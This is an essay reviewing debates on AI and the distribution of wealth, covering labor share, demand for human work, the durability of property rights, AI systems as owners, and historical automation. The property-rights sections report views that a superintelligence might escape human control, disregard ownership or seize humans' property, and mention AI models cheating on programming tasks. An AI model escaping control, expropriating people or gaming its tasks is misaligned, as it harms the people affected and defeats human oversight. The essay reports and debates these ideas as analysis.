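Albrecht's analysis also holds fixed the set of tasks that machines can do. If automation spreads to new tasks fast enough, the capital share can rise toward 100% even when tasks are complements, as the bottom row of the table above shows.

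A capital share well below 100% would still make incomes much more unequal. In the earlier example of the richest tenth of households, doubling the capital share from 40% to 80% would raise their share of all income from 43% to 61%, two thirds of the way to the share they would receive if wages vanished. Ownership could also become more concentrated after accumulation stopped. Albrecht treats all savers as equally patient, but if some are more patient than others, a return just high enough for the most patient to maintain their wealth is too low for everyone else, who gradually spend theirs. Albrecht's argument is a good reason to doubt that the labor share will fall to zero, but a weak reason to expect inequality to stay near its present level.

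### Work that buyers want a person to do

In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas argues that people will keep a substantial share of income even if machines can produce every ordinary good. Imas teaches at the University of Chicago and directs work on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind. He expects spending to move toward what he calls the relational sector, the goods and services for which buyers pay more because a human takes part. Starbucks, his opening example, tried to run its cafes with more automation and fewer workers, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per store.

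As people get richer, they change how they divide their spending. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900 and under 2% do now, because people can eat only so much and spent their extra income on other things. Imas cites a 2021 study by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute over 75% of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and the rest to changes in relative prices. In 2022 the highest-earning fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the lowest fifth overall, but the ratio was much larger for eating out, entertainment and education. If AI makes ordinary households rich, they may spend the way rich households do today.

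Imas claims only that the labor share won't shrink to nothing, not that it will stay where it is. He also doesn't expect everyone to become an artist. In the discussion with Patel, he said that even if a doctor's paperwork, phone calls and diagnosis were all automated, patients would still pay the doctor to deliver the news and support them. He counts teaching, nursing, therapy, child care and hospitality as relational, and says these sectors employ nearly 50 million Americans.

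Imas thinks exclusivity makes this demand hard to satisfy. *Mimetic Dominance and the Economics of Exclusion* (Imas and Madarász, 2020) proposes that people value a thing more when others want it and can't have it. In its experiments, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for the same product when they learned that a random group of others couldn't buy it. The participants were anonymous, so they weren't paying more to show off.

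Imas and Graelin Mandel then tested whether AI weakens the effect. Participants bid real money for art prints. The researchers told some that a person had made the print and others that AI had, and described it as either the only copy or one of 500. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a human-made print but only 21% to the value of an AI-made one. Imas told Patel that exclusivity made no difference for AI prints, which doesn't match the 21% in his essay. Whichever figure is right, people seem to think of AI art as something that could always be copied.

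The experiment is good evidence that human involvement can add to the price of art, but it doesn't measure how much of their income people would spend on human work if machines made everything else cheaply. The 44% premium for a unique print isn't evidence about nurses or baristas, because their customers aren't looking for something no one else has. Most of their work still requires a person, so their current pay mainly reflects the lack of a machine that could replace them.

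Buyers also have to know who made the product. In research that Columbia Business School describes, people generally couldn't tell human art from AI art, even when they were sure they could. But they valued work labeled as human-made more when they saw it beside AI work. ProMarket's *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026) reports a similar pattern for songs. However, people may not act on the preferences they state. In an experiment that Stuff (2025) describes, people spent as long reading a story labeled as AI-written as one labeled as human-written, though almost 40% said afterward that they would have paid less for AI work.

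An online image market offers a test with actual sales. After it allowed AI images, it had 88% more active sellers per month than comparable markets without them, and the number of artists not using AI fell by an additional 23%, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. Average quality rose, and the AI images added variety. Many buyers of such images just need a picture and don't care about the artist, so this is close to a worst case for human work, but it does show that a job can be creative without being relational.

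### Why machines might keep absorbing the spending

Trammell takes the possibility of a high labor share seriously and has worked out how little it would require. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he imagines a person whose satisfaction is

10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the amount of machine-made goods, L is the amount of human work and e is about 2.718. Machines can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and people at most one, so this person could live very well without human work. Now suppose L stays at 1 while K grows. Prices follow the value of one more unit, so human work receives 9% of spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5, and 99% when K is 10. The person has so much of what machines make that a little more is worth almost nothing.

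Human work keeps a large share of income whenever the value of an extra machine-made good falls by more than half each time the quantity doubles. Trammell thinks this will eventually happen for any fixed list of goods. For example, someone with a warehouse full of luxury cars and excellent food would prefer one concert ticket to twice as much of both.

But the list of goods keeps growing. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would soon have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their money on singers. A thousand years later, people spend almost nothing on singers, because inventors came up with cars and phones, which no number of horses could replace. The original Coca-Cola fell from over 50% of US soda sales in 1940 to under 20% today because rivals kept inventing other drinks, even though people still liked it and its maker could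 limit the supply. Trammell expects AI to invent new goods much faster than people have.

Both sides cite the economist Joachim Hubmer. He found that richer American households spend a larger share of their money on goods that take a lot of labor to produce, which supports Imas. Yet the US labor share fell as the country got richer, because new technology created uses for capital faster than spending shifted toward those goods. Imas thinks the past is a poor guide, since most families bought machine-made shirts and chairs when they were too poor to afford anything else. He suggests looking at billionaires, who buy handmade clothes and hand-prepared food. In a comment under Imas's essay, Trammell replied that this is like trying to predict how an American with $40,000 a year spends money by studying a rich person in medieval England, who couldn't buy most of what the American buys.

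Human work competes for people's time as well as their money. If machine-made entertainment became extraordinarily good, watching a human perform would mean missing something better. Demand for human performances could then fall even if they were free, just as most people wouldn't go back to riding free horses. Spending could also go to other scarce things, such as natural beaches and minerals, or to contests like war and litigation, in which each side wants more than its opponent has. Mining currently makes up 1.2% of the US economy, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation make up less than 0.6%. That comparison uses a much narrower definition of human work than Imas's 50 million jobs, and much of the disagreement is about how many of those jobs would survive if machines could do them equally well.

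Trammell also replies that some people will never have enough machine-made goods, even if most people eventually do, because they want to explore space, live much longer, spread a religion or simply be the richest person alive. A utilitarian philanthropist, for example, could turn each additional machine into a happy artificial mind. People like this have more reason to save than people who are satisfied. Over time they, or in principle just one of them, will own most of the wealth, and the economy will produce what they want.

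Imas replied in the discussion with Patel that preferences don't usually work this way. Great industrialists have historically wanted admiration, so they built libraries and bought things, and their accumulation ended when they died. Imas also expects rich people to spend more and invest less once abundant capital lowers returns. Trammell thinks a few people have always wanted to accumulate without end, and that they failed to take over the economy only because their heirs and foundations spent the money. Imas had no answer to the point that, with wealth so concentrated, a few such people might be enough.

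### How quickly people get enough

Imas and Trammell agree more than their essays suggest. Both think some goods will eventually need no human work anywhere in their supply chains. The capital share will then depend on whether people find valuable uses for machines' output as fast as it grows.

The number of transistors in the world has grown perhaps a trillionfold, yet according to work by Charles Jones that Patel mentioned, the share of the economy that pays for computing has been decreasing. Trammell's gloomy version of Moore's law, the long-running trend toward cheaper computing, is that the value of a calculation halves every 18 months because people are running out of things to calculate. Rents for H100 chips have recently risen, however, because better AI models have made the same chip more useful.

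Nobody has measured this for the economy as a whole. Imas says economists don't know how strongly demand for most goods responds to price, and that the main US database of job tasks is poor and rarely updated. He wants researchers to ask people what they would pay for a fully automated service, and for the same service if a human still did one of the tasks. Such surveys could show which of today's jobs are relational. But as Patel pointed out, they can't show how much people will want machine-made goods that nobody has invented yet, and Trammell's forecast depends on those goods.

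## Whether property rights would last, and whether unequal wealth means unequal lives

Both sides of the debate over wages assume that shares bought today will still pay their owners when machines do most of the work. A share is a claim on a company's profits. Like a 200-year trust, it keeps paying its owner only while courts can enforce that claim and a government is able and willing to back the courts.

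Even a small yearly risk matters over such long periods. If owners have a 1% chance each year of losing everything to war, fraud or confiscation, a fortune has a 37% chance of surviving one century and a 13% chance of surviving two. If the risk is 0.1% a year, the chances are 90% and 82%. But whoever confiscates a fortune often keeps it or gives it to allies, so wealth can change hands and remain just as concentrated. So weak property rights give good reason to doubt that today's rich families will stay rich, but much less reason to expect equality.

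### Whether very capable AI would respect ownership

When Patel introduced his essay with Trammell, he said the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors would end up "controlling all the galaxies". Several people who write about AI risk thought this missed a larger problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for more than two decades, saw no reason for a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) to care about human property law. He compared claiming to own a superintelligence to waving a handwritten note at the sea. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, pointed out that ownership hasn't reliably survived even past upheavals.

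The AI researcher Jan Kulveit regards trust in AI shares as a second illusion that people adopt after giving up the belief that their work will always be valuable. Kulveit expects people who no longer supply useful work or useful force to lose their influence over the state, and with it the protection of their property. Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, finds it odd that AI could become so capable yet remain under human control and subject to property law as people understood it in 2025. He finds it more realistic that AI would escape human control. If AI makes everything abundant instead, he expects ideas about property to change considerably.

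The essay *On Owning Galaxies* develops this objection. Its main example is the Aztec empire, which was rich but lost its gold because it was militarily weaker than Spain. A chief executive whose AI obeyed nobody else would likewise be unlikely to resign just because the board had a legal right to demand it. A superintelligence could even end up with everything without breaking the law, by persuading people to sign contracts they didn't understand. Even a benevolent one might not protect present fortunes, because it would have no moral reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that happened to exist when it arrived.

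Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied that property could survive if developers succeed in training AI systems to follow published instructions to serve their users well and obey the law, as they are already trying to do. If this training kept working as AI became superintelligent, institutions after the transition could grow out of present ones. Many of the people in charge would be rich and want to keep the existing system, and hardly anyone would have time to design another. Critics answered that AI models that cheat on programming tasks haven't really absorbed their instructions. Alexander agreed that current training doesn't fully work, and defended the survival of property only as one possibility among many.

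Trammell and Patel present their conclusion as conditional. They explore what follows if capital drives growth and Piketty's model applies, and they don't try to combine this with every other possible effect of AI. This is a fair defense of their arithmetic, but the essay doesn't estimate how likely those conditions are to hold, so it gives an investor or a legislator little idea of what to expect.

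### AI systems as owners

Trammell and Patel expect trusts and foundations to accumulate a growing share of wealth, but they don't consider AI systems that own property themselves. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks such systems would eventually hold most wealth. The same compound growth that favors patient families would favor an AI even more, since it has no household to support and could reinvest nearly everything. If AI systems started with 0.1% of all wealth and their holdings grew by 30% a year while people's grew by 25%, the AI systems would own half of all wealth after about 176 years.

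People in that example would still be getting richer, but they would depend on owners who no longer needed them. Mowshowitz thinks AI systems might then agree to respect one another's property and seize everyone else's, as has often happened to groups with great wealth and little power. Forbidding AI systems to own anything would cause other problems by making it hard for them to do business.

Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that letting AI systems own property would make human property safer. In Assadi's view, property rights last because an owner who helps to rob others has to worry about being next, not because of affection or who would win a fight. The other 49 US states could amend the Constitution and seize Alaska's roughly $1 trillion of non-federal property, but owners everywhere would then feel less secure, and many would stop investing. Between 1918 and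 1921 the Bolsheviks nationalized industry, requisitioned crops and eliminated private trade. Economic activity collapsed, and Lenin restored some private property within a few years. Assadi argues that AI systems with their own property would have similar reasons not to rob people.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) also want AI systems to be able to own property, make contracts and sue, as corporations can. Their game-theoretic models suggest that under present law, people and AI systems are likely to be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by permanently disempowering or destroying the other, whatever the other does, even though the conflict would be very harmful. Assadi notes that their proposal assumes AI systems will want to buy human labor. Full automation would remove most of that trade. Assadi's own argument requires only that AI systems rely on one another to respect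 property.

That condition fails if a single AI quickly becomes more powerful than everyone else combined, because it would have nobody to fear. In January 2026 Assadi put the chance of such a rapid software-driven takeoff at 5–10%, but that was before much of the recent progress in automating AI research. The condition also fails if AI systems can coordinate well enough to rob people without endangering one another. Assadi thinks this would be harder if people and AI gradually mixed in the same firms and markets. A sudden encounter between two separate societies would be more dangerous, as when Europeans colonized Tasmania in the 19th century and took everything.

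One of Assadi's own examples shows a weakness in the argument. The US government took the Cherokee's land under Andrew Jackson. Assadi considers this a mistake even from a selfish point of view, because it made other tribes less willing to negotiate. Yet white Americans' property remained secure. Taking everything from one clearly marked group evidently doesn't have to destroy trust among everyone else, and humans would be a very clearly marked group.

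### What has broken up fortunes in the past

The long history of inequality supports Trammell and Patel in one respect, since wealth has usually become more concentrated in peaceful times. Scheidel, in *The Great Leveler*, traces inequality from the Stone Age to the present and finds that only four kinds of violent shock have reduced it substantially: mass-mobilization wars, transformative revolutions, the collapse of states, and lethal plagues. Greater equality, in a line that Eaton (2017), in *Is catastrophe the only cure for inequality?*, quotes from the end of the book, "was only ever brought forth in sorrow", with very rare exceptions. Stability favored inequality in ancient Egypt and Victorian England alike, according to a passage from the introduction in niepelt.ch's *Stability vs. Equality?*

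Better measurements for recent centuries broadly agree. Alfani (2024), in *Inequality in history*, finds that inequality of income and wealth has tended to grow continuously since about 1300, except in the century or so after the Black Death and from the start of the First World War to the mid-1970s. These two periods cover about 160 of the past 700 years. The best evidence for the first five centuries comes from Europe. *Economic Inequality in Preindustrial Times* (Alfani 2021) reports that inequality there rose almost everywhere except after the Black Death.

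The four shocks haven't reduced inequality equally reliably. The Black Death killed about half the population of Europe and the Mediterranean and reduced inequality for a long time, according to Alfani's *Pandemics and inequality* (2020). Later plagues and the cholera epidemics of the 19th century had no comparable effect, according to Naked Capitalism's *Pandemics and Inequality* (2020). The leveling of the 20th century was partial. The richest tenth in Western economies held 80–90% of wealth in the 19th century and hold 60–70% today, according to Johnson's *The Embarrassment of Riches*. Their share is still well below its old peak even though it has recovered a good deal since the two world wars.

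Governments have sometimes redistributed property without a revolution. After the Second World War, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan transferred much of their farmland from landlords to tenants. These reforms are hard to count as purely peaceful, because they followed a war and governments feared communism. Iacono, in *Book Review*, hopes that Scheidel's work will lead other scholars to study how inequality can fall peacefully. The three decades after 1945 are an obvious period to examine, since inequality kept falling in rich countries long after the fighting stopped. Historians can't easily tell whether those countries would have adopted the taxes and public services of those years without the war.

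Inequality could rise for five centuries even if new families repeatedly replaced old ones at the top, so persistent concentration doesn't mean that the same families stayed rich. Some old owners did last a long time. Assadi notes that the British didn't confiscate all property in India, and that some royal houses from before colonial rule kept their lands until 1948. They lost those lands soon after India became independent.

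Plagues and wars may also affect inequality differently in an economy that doesn't need workers. The Black Death left half as many people to farm the same land, so survivors could demand better pay. If half the population died under full automation, machines would produce nearly as much as before, and the dead owners' heirs would inherit the machines. The world wars made governments depend on millions of soldiers and factory workers, which helped them justify heavy taxes on the rich. A government with a robotic army wouldn't depend on so many people, and Trammell and Patel point out that it could also suppress a revolution more easily. They suspect that AI will end the shocks that used to break up fortunes, and they could be right even if plagues and wars continue. But no earlier elite owned property more intelligent than itself, so the rich could lose their fortunes in a way that has no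 precedent.

### Whether wealth gaps matter if everyone lives well

Property rights might last and wealth might become extremely concentrated without making most people poor. For example, a community might have one very rich owner and 1,000 households that live on wages. After full automation, the wages are gone and the owner has $1 trillion, which earns 10%, or $100 billion, a year (all figures are in today's prices). A 1% tax on that income, shared equally among the households, would give each one $1 million a year.

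| | Today | After full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary household's yearly consumption | $50,000 | about $1 million |
| Owner's yearly consumption | $5 million | $20 million |
| Ratio of the owner's consumption to theirs | 100 | about 20 |
| Ordinary household's wealth | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Owner's wealth | $1 billion | $1 trillion |
| Ratio of the owner's wealth to theirs | 10,000 | 10 million |

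Nobody is poor in absolute terms. The gap in consumption has shrunk by four fifths, while the gap in wealth is 1,000 times as large.

Alexander makes a similar calculation in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415*. If the economy grows 100-fold, someone who puts $25,000 in the stock market now would have $2.5 million. People with no savings could remain as well off as they are now if governments and charities together redistributed 1% of wealth. If the economy grew a million-fold, as it might if people colonized the solar system, 0.0001% would be enough. About 2% of US income now goes to charity and 25% to government redistribution, so Alexander expects society to reach these targets. The $2.5 million figure depends on existing shares growing as fast as the whole economy, which may not happen if new private companies capture much of the growth.

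Alexander concedes that people in the first industries AI affects could have a very bad time before the growth arrives, perhaps for longer than their savings last. His argument is about life after the transition and is aimed at well-off people who fear joining a "permanent underclass". It is less reassuring for someone who loses a job early and has no savings.

Mowshowitz also thinks inequality of wealth needn't be a problem in itself. If everyone were 1,000 times richer and no longer aged, he would be happy for others to own galaxies. He thinks some redistribution would be necessary to keep people without capital alive, but that a very small tax could pay for it. Thompson asks whether it matters who owns the robots if the robots meet every material desire. He accepts that people would still be envious, because they judge their lives against other people's. He thinks social media has made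 people feel worse off by showing them how the rich live, even as technology made them richer.

The economist Tom Holden has argued that inequality of consumption is what matters, and that a government worried about it should tax consumption instead of capital. Taking capital from its owners reduces investment, which is especially harmful when capital is the only thing that produces anything. In a note added to their essay in response, Trammell and Patel agree that a consumption tax could equalize incomes after tax, but they expect it to slow growth about as much as redistributing capital would. They say that only redistributing capital would keep wealth and income before tax from becoming extremely unequal. Patel thinks gaps that large would be hard to justify even if everyone else lived very well.

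### Power, scarcity and dependence

The owner in the example consumes only $20 million a year but saves about $99 billion, which is 99 times what all 1,000 households spend together. A fraction of that could pay for election campaigns, newspapers, lawyers or private armies. Low consumption can therefore hide a great deal of power, and this was largely Piketty's point when he asked about billionaires' political donations. Trammell and Patel say that, beyond what people can buy, political power is the main reason to care who owns capital. Alexander also calls rule by a tiny number of rich people a serious danger, but he sees it more as a threat to democracy and freedom than as a reason to fear personal poverty.

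Abundant machines also don't create more beaches or more land in central Paris. In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander suggests that land on Earth and authentic old objects could become prestige goods, and doesn't find inequality in such things especially harmful. Inequality would be harmful if people needed the scarce goods. Suppose a household with the average income of $50,000 spends $5,000 on land, mostly through its rent. If the economy grows 100-fold and land becomes 100 times as expensive, the household needs $545,000 a year to live as it did before. That is 11% of the new average income of $5 million, instead of the 1% in Alexander's calculation. Supporting everyone would then take a much larger share of income, but still less than half the share that US governments redistribute now.

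People who live on transfers also depend on someone continuing to pay them. If the tax in the example ended, each household would have only the $10,000 a year that its $100,000 earns. Mowshowitz accepts that support for people with no economic or political leverage amounts to charity, even when a government provides it. In Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Alexander points out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth. Alexander jokes that the worst case would be owning a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies, though he later said he had probably got the essay's tone wrong. Pledges like Amodei's aren't legally binding, and they help only the people donors choose to help.

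A gift of capital would be more secure than a yearly payment. In the example, a one-time transfer of 1% of the owner's wealth would give each household $10 million, enough to earn $1 million a year at the same 10% return. The household would own the capital, so its income wouldn't depend on anyone's continued goodwill. But that income would grow only if the household saved some of it, and the household would need lasting property rights as much as the owner does.

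Comfort also wouldn't restore social mobility, which Laine feared would disappear once money could buy any talent. Alexander replies that people have many kinds of status besides wealth, and that most would rarely meet a plutocrat, since the world has about 3,000 billionaires and the galaxy has about 400 billion stars. The largest gaps might be between generations. If everyone received $50,000 a year and investments grew 1,000-fold in the first year of an AI boom, someone who saved half would have $25 million a year later. People born centuries afterward would have missed that year and the compound growth since. Envy of billionaires might then matter less, but wealth would still depend on an accident of birth, in this case when someone was born.

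### The dispute over *AI 2040*

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* turned these disagreements into an argument about policy. In this scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project, a research group that forecasts AI, calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes it as a wish list and a positive vision.

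In the epilogue of *AI 2040*, people receive tradable property rights over resources in space. People who were rich before the transition use their assets on Earth to buy other people's claims, including entire galaxies. The earlier distribution of wealth thus carries over into space and becomes permanent, although even the poor are rich by the standards of 2026. One author later explained in an online discussion that the epilogue was meant to give concrete examples of possible solutions. In practice, the author would prefer to leave most such problems to AI systems philosophically competent enough to solve them.

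A critic who welcomed most of the plan argued that this ending is unacceptable. People may always want more years of life, even after they have enough luxury goods. Over very long periods, survival and thought depend on a finite supply of usable energy, so someone with 1,000 galaxies could live roughly 1,000 times as long as someone with one. The critic also feared that people who expect the distribution of wealth to freeze will take reckless risks to get rich first, and will oppose safety measures that might delay them. Both are better reasons to object than envy, although the first depends on physics and desires in the extremely distant future, while the second could affect behavior now.

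The critic thinks a permanent underclass could be avoided without redistributing existing fortunes. One solution would be to give everyone an equal share of space and forbid them to sell it, lease it for long periods or use it as collateral. Many countries already ban the sale of organs, and Americans can't sign away their Social Security benefits. After the Soviet Union collapsed, by contrast, ordinary Russians received tradable vouchers for shares in state companies. Many sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled much of the economy. A ban on sales would prevent some exchanges that both sides want, but it would also stop a temporary need for cash from becoming a permanent loss.

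Another solution would be to leave most of space unallocated at first. The critic suggests assigning everything within 1,000 light-years now, and each further 1,000 light-years later through competitions or civic decisions open to new generations. The first round would cover only 0.1% of the volume within 10,000 light-years. The scenario had suggested something similar, with 10% of resources allocated immediately, 10% after a century and 10% after a millennium. A reader pointed out that people could win later rounds by making copies of themselves. The critic proposed counting all of a person's copies as one person, but conceded that copying could make the process fail. Another reader doubted that property rights alone would be stable, because the rich could use their wealth to take more from everyone else.

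Any of these rules would be hard to enforce. If someone conquered an occupied galaxy, people in nearby galaxies might not learn of it for millions of years, according to Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026). Police and courts that respond to crimes would be almost useless at such distances, so Forethought considers putting superintelligent surveillance on every spacecraft before it leaves. Whoever wrote the rules for those first spacecraft could determine who owns what for millions of years.

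## What earlier waves of technology did to inequality

Nobody can test a forecast about who will own galaxies, but machines have been replacing workers for about 250 years. Inequality rose during some periods of rapid technical change and fell during others, and historians still disagree about Britain's industrial revolution. If new technology had usually increased inequality, that would be some reason to expect AI to do the same.

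### Industrial Britain

According to *Engels' pause* (Allen 2009), British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the real wage (what a worker's pay could buy) rose by only 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%. Allen named the first period after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in 1845. By Allen's estimates, labor's share of national income fell from about 60% in the late 18th century to about half around 1850, then returned to 60% by 1900. The rate of profit rose from near 10% a year to more than 20%.

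Allen explains both the pause and its end with one model. Inventions such as mechanical spinning and the steam engine made workers more productive, but only if they had enough machines, buildings and housing. Capital and labor were hard to substitute for each other, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.2 in 1810, so when capital fell behind what the new technology required, its owners could earn far more from it. Suppose, leaving land aside, that capital starts with a third of all income, and that better technology, which has the same effect as extra workers, reduces capital per effective worker by 10%. At an elasticity of 0.2, capital's share of income rises from 33% to 43%.

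Workers saved almost nothing, so investment came out of profits and rents. As profits grew, investment rose from about 6% of national income in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s. In Allen's account, the capitalists' saving eventually gave the country enough capital for wages to begin keeping up with output, which ended the pause. Saving can have this effect when capital and labor are complements.

Other historians doubt that wages lagged so far behind. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, finds that Allen's method actually gives output growth of 39%, and that newer data give almost the same figure. Estimates of wage growth vary much more.

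| Britain, 1780–1840 | Growth |
|---|---|
| Output per worker, Allen's figure | 46% |
| Output per worker, newer data | 38% |
| Real wages, Feinstein | 12% |
| Real wages, Feinstein's pay data with Allen's prices | 18% |
| Real wages, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wages, Clark | 47% |

Wages lag badly in the first two series, slightly in the third and not at all in the fourth. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer the two higher series, and Allen notes that even Clark's contains a pause. But Humphries and Weisdorf (2019) point out in *Unreal wages?* that most estimates start from daily wages, and nobody knows how many days a year day laborers worked. They used payments to workers hired by the year instead, and concluded that the usual method understates incomes during the industrial revolution.

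Crafts also disputes the fall in labor's share. Workers spent much of their pay on food, while the price of what many of them made, especially cotton cloth, fell quickly. Their pay could therefore buy little more than before even if employers were paying out the same fraction of their sales revenue. Crafts calculates the labor share by adjusting wages for the prices of everything Britain produced, and gets 56% in 1800 and 60% in 1860. Allen's figure for 1860 was 44%. Profits did rise, from 17% of national income in 1770 to 31% in 1860, but mostly at the expense of landlords, whose share fell from 22% to 8.5%. Allen's own later estimates, from tables of income by social class, also put labor's share at 55–57% from 1798 to 1867. Crafts's case is probably the stronger one. Workers' living standards may well have lagged behind output for two generations, but the evidence that income moved from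 workers to owners is weak.

Machines may not have been the main reason for the lag. *When Did Growth Begin?* (2025) attributes it to rapid population growth, which held wages down. Allen's model partly supports this, since the pause disappears in a simulation with no population growth. But the population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising, so population growth can't be the whole explanation.

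Machines clearly did great harm to some workers. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) follows the handloom weavers, who at first gained from automation. Spinning machines produced cheap yarn, which increased the demand for weavers, and thousands of people took up the trade. Then factories adopted the power loom. Handloom weavers' average weekly pay fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820, while pay in cotton factories stayed near 120. Yet the number of handloom weavers kept growing, to about 240,000, because the factories employed only 11,000 weavers in 1820 and no other industry was booming. Politics made things worse, since fewer than 10% of British men could vote before 1832 and workers had no legal right to bargain collectively. New kinds of work didn't become widespread until after about 1850, too late for most of the weavers.

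### Schools and machines in the United States

Pay gaps between more and less educated Americans widened from the 1820s to 1914, narrowed sharply until about 1950, and have widened greatly since 1980. Technology advanced quickly in all three periods. Goldin and Katz (2007) report in *The Race between Education and Technology* that labor productivity grew by 2.75% a year in the 1960s while the distribution of income hardly changed.

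Their explanation is that new technology keeps raising demand for educated workers, while schools and colleges keep raising the supply. Pay gaps widen when demand grows faster and narrow when supply does. Autor, Goldin and Katz (2020), in *Extending the Race between Education and Technology*, express this as

ln(college wage ÷ high school wage) = (D − ln(college workers ÷ high school workers)) ÷ σ

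where D measures relative demand for college workers and σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two groups. They estimate σ at about 1.6, so 10% more college workers, relative to high school workers, lowers their relative pay by about 6%.

College workers earned roughly 63% more than high school workers in 1939, 49% more in 1979 and 96% more in 2017. The formula implies that relative demand for college workers grew by about 2.7% a year from 1939 to 1979 and 3.3% a year from 1979 to 2017. Technology favored the educated at a fairly similar pace in both periods. Supply growth changed more, falling from 3.1% a year before 1979 to 2.1% afterward. Autor and colleagues attribute 62% of the turnaround in the pay gap to this slowdown.

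A large expansion of schooling was behind those figures. From about 1910, communities across the country made high school available to most teenagers. Americans born in 1876 had 7.3 years of schooling by age 30, compared with 13.2 for those born in 1951. The gains then slowed from 0.8 years per decade to 0.3.

Supply and demand don't explain everything. Most of the narrowing between 1940 and 1980 happened in the 1940s, when unions were strong, workers were scarce and the government was holding down wage differences as part of the war effort. Autor and colleagues treat this as an exception to their model. Since 2000, a growing part of wage inequality has been among college graduates. Rising returns to education account for 75% of the increase in wage inequality from 1980 to 2000, but only 38% of the increase from 2000 to 2017.

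The mid-century decades are good evidence that rapid technical change doesn't have to widen gaps in pay. They are weaker evidence of what happens when governments do nothing new, because governments built the schools and controlled wages during the war. Taxpayers paid for much of the cost of mass schooling, which raised the earnings of people whose parents could never have afforded it, although this wasn't redistribution in the usual sense.

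### The telephone operators

In the early 1900s, operating a telephone switchboard was among the most common jobs for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switching in over half of the US telephone network, which eliminated most of these jobs. Cities switched at different times, so *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares young women in cities that had automated with those in cities that hadn't yet.

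Young women who reached working age after the change were as likely to have a job as those who reached it earlier. Clerical work and lower-skilled service jobs grew enough to replace the lost positions. But *Answering the Call of Automation* used family-history records to follow women who were already operators from one census to the next, and found that ten years later they were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations or to have stopped working.

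Telephone operators did a narrow task, but AT&T needed nearly a century to replace them. According to Feigenbaum and Gross in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, this was because almost everything else the company did depended on how the operators worked. The delay probably helped younger women, who could see the job disappearing and train for something else. If AI takes over a job within five years, most of the people affected will already be doing it, so the experience of the existing operators will be a better guide than that of the younger women.

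### Automation and American wages since 1980

The race between education and technology treats technology as a steady push toward educated workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022), in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality*, instead measure how much of its work each group of workers lost to machines. They divide workers into groups by characteristics such as education, age and sex. For each industry, they then multiply three numbers:

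(fraction of the group's pay that comes from the industry) × (how concentrated the group is in the industry's routine jobs, relative to the average) × (percentage fall in the industry's labor share)

The group's total task displacement is the sum over all industries. For example, men without a college degree might earn 40% of their pay in car manufacturing and be 1.5 times as concentrated in its routine jobs as the average car worker. If the industry's labor share fell by 20% and their other industries didn't automate, they would lose 0.4 × 1.5 × 20% = 12% of their tasks.

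Groups of workers that lost more tasks to automation saw their pay fall relative to others'. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that these relative declines account for 50–70% of the changes in the US wage structure over four decades. Most of the workers who lost out specialized in routine work in industries that automated quickly.

The main weakness is that the measure infers automation from a falling labor share. An industry's labor share can also fall because its firms gain market power or its unions weaken. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore also use a version that counts only the part of the fall they can link to automation. They conclude that market power and weaker unions played no major role, but say their measure does pick up some offshoring. The 50–70% figure covers only pay differences between groups. It leaves out differences within groups and all income from capital, including the higher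 returns on wealth that Moll, Rachel and Restrepo attribute to automation.

This result and the one about schooling are compatible because they answer different questions. Autor and colleagues ask why one pay gap began to grow after 1979, when it had been shrinking, while Acemoglu and Restrepo ask why some groups did so much worse than others as it grew. Acemoglu and Restrepo's work also helps explain how wages could diverge so much without a boom in productivity. A machine that does a job only slightly more cheaply than a person still replaces the person, but society gains only the small saving.

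In a 2020 study, Acemoglu and Restrepo compared US local labor markets whose industries were adopting many industrial robots between 1990 and 2007 with those whose industries weren't. To separate the effect of robots from local booms and slumps, they relied on how quickly the same industries adopted robots in Europe. One more robot per 1,000 workers lowered wages by about 0.4% and the share of people with jobs by about 0.2 percentage points. The total effect was modest, partly because robots were still rare.

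Other rich countries had access to the same technology, but their inequality rose much less. The top 1% received about 10% of pre-tax income in both the United States and Western Europe in 1980, according to the *World Inequality Report 2018*. By 2016 they received about 20% in the United States and 12% in Western Europe, although European manufacturers had been quicker to install robots. Differences in wage bargaining, taxes, education and finance must account for much of that contrast.

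The gap at the bottom of the US pay scale has also stopped growing. Autor and colleagues report that wage inequality among Americans without a college degree barely changed between 2000 and 2017. After 2020, the lowest-paid workers' wages grew faster than everyone else's. David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew estimated in 2023 that this had reversed about a quarter of the increase since 1980 in the gap between high and low wages. They attribute it mainly to a shortage of workers after the pandemic, which let people in badly paid jobs move to better ones. This is limited evidence about technology, but it shows how quickly workers can gain when employers are short of staff.

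### How much top incomes have really risen

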